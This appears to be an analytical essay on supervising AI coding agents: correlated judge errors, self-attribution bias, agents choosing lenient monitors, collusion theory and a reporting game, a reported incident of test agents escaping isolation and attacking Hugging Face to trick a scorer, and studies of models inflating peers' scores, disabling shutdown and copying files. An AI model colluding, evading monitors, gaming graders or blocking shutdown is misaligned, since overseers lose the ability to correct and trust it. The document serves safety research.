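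Some of these sentences are ambiguous, and the "wrong" answer may be a reasonable minority reading. Code usually has clearer answers, so the correlation there could be lower. But Kohli found a similar deficit on a separate test in which judges picked the better of two chatbot replies. Results are also similar in more demanding subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

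However, at least one of those 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This doesn't help on an exam, because nobody knows which model to believe, but a company can send a change to an engineer whenever even one supervisor objects. Correlated errors are therefore a stronger argument against majority votes than against having several supervisors, provided the engineers have time to check objections raised by only one supervisor.

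### Reviewers that resemble the author

A supervisor can also share errors with the agent it supervises. If a coding agent overlooks the possibility that a refund might exceed the original payment, a reviewer with the same tendencies may overlook it too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges are more generous to models that resemble them. They first needed a measure of resemblance that doesn't just reflect accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The basic measure is

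similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so if the two models actually matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version also takes into account which wrong answers the models prefer and how confident they are.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but on a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

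Those models are about two years old. Newer studies disagree about whether a judge favours its own family, meaning models from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges from every family tested favoured their own. The effect shrank by 61% once the analysis accounted for how predictable the judge found each text, so much of it seems to come from familiarity. In *GAUGE* (2026), which used a seven-point scale, a Claude judge scored agents higher than a GPT judge did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger when the agents were Claude models.

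*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an October study of an AI dental hygiene coach, found that neither judge it tested for favouritism favoured the model from its own family by the study's criterion. It used Qwen and Granite judges to score a Qwen model and a Granite model, with a Gemma judge as a control. Every clear difference in scores favoured the Granite model, so without the control, a high score from the Granite judge could easily have looked like bias. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a judge from the same family as a documentation agent assessed it more harshly than an outside panel on one measure and more leniently on another.

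Family favouritism therefore seems real but inconsistent, and a company can't predict it from the developer's name. It can test for favouritism with the same kind of comparison, using two judges from different families and code from two different agents. Even if the comparison finds no favouritism, a judge can still share the agent's blind spots.

The effect is more clearly dangerous when a model reviews what it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions, either in a new conversation that presented the action as material from a user or in the same conversation where the model had produced it. In one code-review setting, rating a patch in the same conversation made a monitor five times more likely to approve it when it followed a malicious instruction planted in the code.

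The bias also made the ratings less informative. When the model rated patches in a fresh conversation, a correct patch got a higher rating than an incorrect one in about 99% of random pairings. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. More reasoning didn't reliably help. The bias came mainly from the structure of the conversation, and just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

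This problem is easy to avoid by giving the reviewing agent a fresh context, as Anthropic's pipeline for Claude Code already does. But it is also easy to miss in testing, because the bias was much weaker when models rated code that others had written. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples may see excellent results and then get worse ones in use. Khullar and colleagues point out that the failure resembles collusion, although the models were very unlikely to be scheming.

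### Counting sources instead of votes

If models tend to share mistakes, giving them different evidence may make their errors more independent. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this on payments. An AI agent proposes that a company pay a supplier, and 12 monitors decide whether to approve the payment. The monitors are four small models, each run three times, once with the invoice email, once with the company's own record of the supplier, and once with the supplier's website. All 12 also read a short justification from the agent.

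Attackers who wanted a fraud approved had to forge or plant text in one of the three sources, and this reliably fooled only the monitors that read that source. But an attacker who wanted a correct payment blocked only had to put a fake warning in the justification, such as a notice that the supplier was under investigation. These warnings fooled small models from every family, whichever source they read.

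This suggests a rule that approves a payment if the monitors approving it have read at least two different sources. A forged invoice can deceive at most four monitors, all of which read the invoice, so the fraud fails. A rule that counts votes would need at least five approvals to guarantee the same result. If a fake warning makes eight monitors reject a correct payment, the four remaining approvals are too few for the vote-counting rule, but they satisfy the source rule unless all four monitors read the same source.

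On new data, the source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule, and the two were equally safe against fraud. Zanolini had specified this comparison before collecting the data, which makes the result more convincing.

The monitors failed a stricter test, also fixed in advance. No rule for combining monitors' verdicts can be both safe and usable if one attack can make a group of them approve a fraud and another can make all the others reject a correct payment. One fake warning left a correct payment with approvals from only a single source, so no rule for those 12 monitors could withstand every attack in the study. Adding a simple program that compares the payment with the company's record solved the problem for these attacks, because persuasive text has no effect on it. Three frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon,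 also ignored the original fake warnings in all but one case, though Zanolini had not planned this test in advance.

The code-review company could copy some of this by giving one supervisor the code, another a record of the network connections the code makes in a test run, and a third the customer's request. It could also withhold the agent's description of the change. In a control experiment, hiding the justification from Zanolini's monitors removed nearly all the effect of the fake warnings.

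However, payments are an unusually favourable case, because each of the three sources was enough to establish the correct account and amount, so two of them could confirm a payment independently. A customer's request doesn't specify the correct code, and a test run shows only what the code did that time. If the backdoor stays inactive during the test, the connection log will show no sign of it, and the only evidence will be in the code that the first supervisor reads.

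### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Dividing work among models can create failures that no individual model would have produced. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for treating at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

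In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models. So a company can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

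Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents leave a problem to others because it isn't clearly theirs. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they noticed that the program was missing sick patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as somebody else's job. Differences in testing, noticing and trying to fix the harm statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

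Some natural remedies didn't work reliably. The researchers had coders review each other's work, added dedicated reviewers, told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, set up a group chat, and told every coder to take personal responsibility for safety. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work, and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the level of single agents. It also worked for the news recommender with every model except Opus 4.6, where it closed only part of the gap.

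All the models were Claude models, and the agents were mostly building software rather than supervising. But a company with several narrow supervisors could easily run into the same problem. One supervisor might find no new network connections and another no edits to the tests, while neither is responsible for checking whether the change is safe. It would probably help to have a written list of what the whole system must never do and to make one supervisor responsible for applying it.

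But that remedy partly undoes the split, because a safety lead that understands the whole system and can change any file closely resembles the dangerous component in Soares's objection. The company could limit its supervisor to blocking changes and alerting an engineer, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that version. The closest one they tested, in which coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, was not reliable.

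### Letting agents choose their monitors

Letting the agent choose which of several supervisors reviews a given change would be a bad idea. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to a monitor of their choice. The misbehaviour included using a leaked answer to a mathematics problem and tailoring advice to a user's age. A separate model, GPT-5, judged when a report was warranted.

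When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the warranted cases on average. Requiring or rewarding use of the tools produced many more reports, but almost all were about minor cases or nothing at all. The models never reported a case that GPT-5 rated as highly severe.

Most of the models also preferred an AI monitor to a human one. To find out why, Golchin and Wetter had the models choose between the AI and a junior, senior or lead human monitor, with otherwise identical descriptions. The models sent nearly all their reports to the AI or the junior monitor, and almost none to the lead. The researchers conclude that models pick whichever monitor they expect to be most lenient.

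The models' explanation was that an AI is more efficient and saves people time. That makes some sense for small matters, which a considerate employee would also take to a junior colleague, but models gave the same explanation in severe cases, after describing them as minor. Whether the cause is leniency or misplaced consideration, the serious cases don't reach the strictest monitor.

A company might let its coding agent choose its own supervisor without noticing. This would happen if changes labelled "documentation" went to the cheapest reviewer and the agent wrote the labels. A script that assigns reviewers according to which files have changed would avoid this, as long as the agent can't edit the script.

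## Whether the supervisors and the supervised would collude

Premise 5 concerns supervisors that notice a bad change and approve it anyway because they are cooperating with the coding agent or with each other. This differs from a shared blind spot, where the supervisors miss the bad change. Testing supervisors with planted backdoors can't rule out collusion, so the company has to work out when a supervisor would have a reason to stay silent.

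### Conditions that help or hinder collusion

Drexler thinks operators can prevent AI systems from colluding even if they trust no individual system. He made the argument in his 2019 report and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990. The argument rests on six conditions, which the last column of the table applies to code review.

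| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | In the code-review case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Ten supervisors instead of one |
| Effect of a defector | A partial conspiracy is enough | The conspiracy fails unless everyone joins | Any supervisor can block a change |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Models from several developers, some trained only to find flaws |
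| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information flows through a few limited channels | Supervisors can't read each other's notes |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can hardly observe | A fresh context for every change |
| Shared knowledge | Everyone knows how things stand | Systems lack strategically useful facts | Reviewers don't know who else reads the change |

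Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to create most of the conditions that make collusion harder. For example, competing models give better answers, and a fixed model that keeps no memory of past cases gives more stable results. But the usual way to supervise agents creates nearly the opposite conditions. When one frontier agent monitors another from the same developer, there are only two systems, they had similar training, and one continually reads the other's text.

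Drexler claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, which is enough to refute the view that advanced AI systems will always collude. An example of an arrangement that fails doesn't disprove this claim. The claim is therefore easier to defend but less useful to a company, which needs to know whether its own arrangement resists collusion.

Adding more systems doesn't always help prevent collusion. One critic pointed out that authoritarian rulers purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a plotter in a large circle can more easily gather enough people for a coup. Whether more systems help depends on how many of them a conspiracy needs. Suppose each of three supervisors would join with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If any one of them can block a change, the conspiracy needs all three, and the chance of that is 34%. If blocking takes two objections, it needs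 only two, and the chance is 78%. Requiring two objections would spare the engineers nearly all the false alarms, but it would also make collusion much easier.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Drexler underestimates systems that are much more intelligent than people. He argued in an online discussion with Drexler that if twenty such systems can all get a better outcome by cooperating, it is hubris to expect that people can prevent it. Each system could estimate how the others are likely to reason, and cooperate with those that seem likely enough to cooperate in return. People couldn't join this bargain because they can't model the AIs' reasoning well enough. If they could, Yudkowsky added, they could negotiate with a single AI and wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of several.

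Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that nobody had produced an explicit argument that collusion was inevitable. He also rejected the picture of the systems as twenty minds bargaining with one another. A model trained to predict text can know a great deal and perform very well without having goals that it could advance by bargaining.

Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof either. He accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could do anything to protect the world from stronger systems built six months later. Drexler thought they could, by helping people design and test defences in advance. This disagreement matters less for code review, where a supervisor only has to report a backdoor, so Yudkowsky's concession covers much of what the company needs as long as its supervisors are weak.

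Another of Yudkowsky's objections applies to supervisors of any strength. AIs that detect each other's deceptions have to think about other minds, adversaries and deception, and he would rather not have a potentially dangerous system think about these subjects at all. He considered it safer to build one system that works on a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. A monitor that looks for disguised backdoors has to think about deception, but a proof checker or a classifier that looks only for new network connections doesn't. This is another reason to give supervisors only narrow questions.

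### Whether the AIs' interests conflict enough

If the AIs' interests were sufficiently opposed, they would have little to gain from colluding. One participant in the discussion argued that AIs with different long-term plans for the world are natural rivals, because only one of them can ultimately carry out its plan. Such an AI would have no more reason to ally with another AI than with people, and any alliance would last only until one member could overpower the rest.

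Another participant replied that rivals can still share an interest in escaping human control. Suppose each of two AIs values getting its way at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If people shut both down, each gets 0. If they escape together and then toss a coin to decide which one gets its way, each can expect 0.5, so both prefer to cooperate even though they want incompatible things. They would be indifferent only if each minded the other's success as much as it valued its own. Losing would then be worth −1, and the coin toss would be worth

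0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0,

the same as being shut down.

Yudkowsky endorsed this reply. He accepted that an AI might expose another AI whose goals were exactly opposite to its own, but thought building such a pair would require far more control over AI goals than current methods give.

The reply seems right about AIs with ambitions for the whole world. But a supervisor's conflict with an agent can be much more limited. If training rewards one model for getting code approved and another for finding flaws, they are opponents on each code change. This would discourage them from doing each other casual favours, but it might not prevent collusion if both models also wanted something larger that depended on escaping supervision.

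AI systems could also ally with people. Some participants thought that at least one of twenty AI systems would probably be at least partly on people's side. Such a system might have good reason to expose the others.

### A reporting game

A simple game shows how much the number of supervisors matters. Several self-interested supervisors have noticed the same backdoor, and each must decide whether to report it without knowing what the others will do. If all of them stay silent, each gains 10, perhaps because the coding agent will later do something they want. If anyone reports, every supervisor that stayed silent loses 10 because the company stops using it. A supervisor that reports gets 1 whatever the others do.

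Let q be the probability that all the others stay silent. Silence is then worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

This is more than the 1 for reporting only if q is above 0.55.

If each of n supervisors independently stays silent with probability p, the probability that all n−1 others stay silent with any given supervisor is q = p^(n−1). Silence is worth it only if p is above 0.55^(1/(n−1)).

| Number of supervisors | Silence is worth it if each of the others stays silent with probability above |
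|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.994 |

These numbers support a view between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's, that a large group designed to resist collusion can do so, but a pair can't be relied on to. In a pair, a supervisor does better to keep quiet if it thinks the other is even slightly more likely than not to do the same. In a group of ten, a supervisor that is 90% sure each of the others will keep quiet should still report, because the chance that all nine do is only 39%.

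The payoffs are arbitrary, but the company has some influence over them. If successful collusion gains each supervisor G, exposure costs it L and reporting pays r, silence is worth it only if q is above

(L + r) / (G + L).

Raising the reward for reporting from 1 to 5 raises the threshold from 0.55 to 0.75, and at a reward of 10, silence is never the better choice. But a large reward also encourages supervisors to report harmless changes. Rewarding only the reports that engineers confirm would discourage this, but it would also reward supervisors for being persuasive, as would retraining a classifier on the blocks that engineers accept.

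Part of the game supports Yudkowsky's position. If all the supervisors stay silent, each gets 10, and a supervisor that alone chose to report would get only 1. If all of them report, each gets 1, and none would gain by switching to silence. Both outcomes are therefore stable, but every supervisor prefers silence. If they can talk beforehand or predict one another well, they should settle on silence however many of them there are. Drexler's conditions on communication and shared knowledge are meant to prevent this, so the large numbers in the table depend on those conditions being met.

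### Supervisors that reason alike

Supervisors may be able to coordinate without communicating. Ten copies of the same model, given the same evidence, will probably make the same decision, so the likely outcomes are that all ten report or all ten stay silent. A copy that understands this only has to compare those two outcomes, and adding an eleventh copy doesn't change the comparison.

Supervisors that are merely similar cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose there is a probability c that all the others reason as this supervisor does and make the same choice. Otherwise they decide independently, each staying silent with probability p. If this supervisor stays silent, the chance that all the others do too is

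q = c + (1 − c) × p^(n−1).

Adding supervisors shrinks the second term but doesn't affect c, so if c is above 0.55, the company can't make silence a bad choice this way. If c and p are both 0.5, silence is worth it in a group of four, where q is about 0.56, but not in a group of five, where q is about 0.53.

Drexler accepts that, for some purposes, an arrangement has to treat several copies of a model as a single source of information, and he says many supervisory roles call for different systems anyway. But models from different developers have been trained on much of the same text. They share mistakes that nobody intended, and they might also share a way of deciding whether to report a problem.

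### One supervisor that always reports

One trusted supervisor can do more than any number of self-interested ones. If it is certain to report the backdoor, the chance that everyone stays silent is zero. The others then lose 10 by staying silent and gain 1 by reporting, so even those that would have liked to collude do better by reporting. This works on copies too, because their agreement with each other no longer protects them.

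Even a trusted supervisor that misses half of all backdoors could be enough to deter collusion. Let d be the probability that the supervisor exposes the backdoor. If all the others are sure to stay silent, silence is worth it only if 1 − d is above 0.55, so the trusted supervisor deters them once d is above 0.45.

But to expose a backdoor, the supervisor has to see the evidence, recognise what it means and get an engineer to act. If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the previous ones have, d is about 0.51. If engineers act on only 60% of the supervisor's correct reports, d falls to about 0.38, and collusion is worth it again.

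This gives the company another reason to avoid sending its engineers too many alarms. In the example of ten bad actions in a million, the engineers found 27% of the bad actions with the sensitive supervisor and 60% with the less sensitive one, so in this game only the less sensitive one would deter collusion.

The average value of d can be misleading, because conspirators can choose which changes to collude on. If they know that the trusted reviewer never recognises a backdoor spread over four changes, they can stay silent about such backdoors and report everything else, which would also give them an excellent record. The company should therefore, as far as possible, keep the other supervisors from learning what the trusted reviewer can detect.

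The trusted supervisor also needs direct access to the evidence and to the engineers. If it reads only a frontier monitor's summary of each change, the monitor controls what the supervisor sees. If a frontier model filters the supervisor's alarms, that model can block them.

### The Hugging Face incident

AI systems have already cooperated on a large scale against their operators' wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR investigated independently.

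Many of the agents probably had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' discussions were among those 198. On 8 July, a stuck agent left a request for help in a shared service for installing software, and others found it and replied. Within three hours, according to METR, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board.

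The agents went on to divide up the work, follow coordinators and veto one another's plans. Their goal was mostly to trick the program that scored their tests. Of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in what Hugging Face's systems might reveal about the scoring.

These agents met several of the conditions that Drexler says help collusion. About 95% of them were instances of a single research model, they could all write to each other once the board existed, and many dealt with each other for days. Their number should have made collusion harder. If each of the 1,200 had had an independent 1% chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting anyone, and none of them did.

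Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead. OpenAI also describes agents that called the activity unethical and refused to join. But others dropped their objections quite easily. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

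In the reporting game's terms, these agents got no reward for reporting, and an agent that walked away didn't stop the rest. So the incident doesn't refute Drexler's claim about groups in which any member can expose the others, but it suggests that having many agents does little to prevent collusion unless they have a way to report it and a reason to use it.

The incident counts more directly against Drexler's assumption that operators can limit what information reaches each AI system. OpenAI had tried to do this, and the agents got around it. OpenAI also found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

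The agents also pursued more than their own results, unlike the supervisors in the game. METR describes agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts because the findings might help others, sometimes after other agents pressured them. It noticed no free-riding. Many of these agents believed that their own tasks were already lost, so they may not have given up much. But the reporting game would underestimate the risk if supervisors were willing to make sacrifices for the systems they watch.

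The agents still did not act as a single unit. They got in the way of each other's work and ignored requests to pause. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages to prove who had sent them, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Why this was not collusion by a supervisor

In the Hugging Face incident, worker agents coordinated with each other. OpenAI hadn't turned on its AI monitors or the model that reviews risky actions before they happen for these tests, so no supervisor had the chance to join in or report them.

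When OpenAI later ran these systems on records of the incident, the systems flagged much of the dangerous activity. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This suggests that the monitors are competent, but it is weaker evidence that they wouldn't collude. OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, and the agents couldn't communicate with the monitors. Given how readily the agents recruited each other, a company shouldn't assume that a monitor they could write to would have refused to join them.

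METR's own AI readers had more reason to be lenient. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and other instances of that model had taken part in the attack.

People also missed a chance to act on a warning. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced the activity to agents that were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' heavy use caused an outage. Repairing the service also erased the board, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. The incident-response leaders hadn't yet understood why the agents' communication mattered. A trusted supervisor that had reported the message board in June might have achieved no more than the security tool did.

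### Models that protect the models they grade

Experiments have come closer to showing collusion by a supervisor. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models acted as a "critic" at a fictional company. In some scenarios, the critic had to evaluate another model's work, and an honest evaluation would lead the company to shut that model down. In others, it managed files on a server that held the other model. Nobody told the critic to protect the other model, but it could read a record of how well the two had worked together.

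All seven models sometimes protected another model by inflating its scores, disabling the mechanism for shutting it down, or copying its files to another server. Some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. The models were most protective of those they had worked well with, but they also protected uncooperative ones. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly model in 99.7% of trials.

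Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical. Such a refusal would be inconvenient in a supervisor but much less dangerous than a false score, because the operators would know that they had no evaluation.

The prompts may have pushed the models into this behavior. Google DeepMind had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once prompts no longer stressed how important the goal was. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. But the models might still have been playing a role that the fictional company seemed to invite, which the researchers list as a possible explanation.

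*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on five of the models, confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. When the original researchers reran that model with the same setup, their results also differed from those they had published. The 99.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do today.

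To test whether the models were being loyal to other AIs, the replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected the human and the AI to a similar extent, which makes solidarity among AIs a less likely explanation. The models may be reluctant to cause serious harm to someone they have worked with. That reluctance would be a flaw in a supervisor, though it would be admirable in many other jobs.

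It is debatable whether this counts as collusion. The other model did nothing to obtain the favour, so there was no agreement between them. But the critics' behaviour wasn't an honest mistake. In 99% of the transcripts in which the model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it recognised the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. Neither these experiments nor the accounts of the Hugging Face incident include a case in which a supervisor and an agent agreed to deceive their operators. However, successful collusion would be hard to find, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

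One-sided protection can still change the result of the reporting game. Suppose each supervisor also loses 5 if anyone's report gets the coding agent shut down. Silence is then worth 10q − 15(1 − q) and reporting is worth −4, so silence is the better choice once q exceeds 44%, down from 55%. To deter the others from staying silent, a trusted supervisor would have to expose more than 56% of backdoors instead of 45%.

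A weak supervisor may also be more prone to this behaviour. In the replication, smaller Qwen3.5 models tended to protect other models more than larger ones did, although the trend was uneven and came from only one model family. If the trend holds more widely, a company that picks a small model because it can't keep up a deception may get one more inclined to go easy on the coding agent. The model's inability to hide its leniency would help only if somebody checked its verdicts.

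The company can remove much of a reviewer's temptation to collude by not telling it what its verdicts lead to and by giving it no history with the agent. A classifier that sees one code change and answers one question about network connections has no reason to protect the agent that wrote the code. A monitor that investigates with tools is harder to keep ignorant, because it may learn what its verdicts lead to from the company's own files, as many of the critics in these experiments did.
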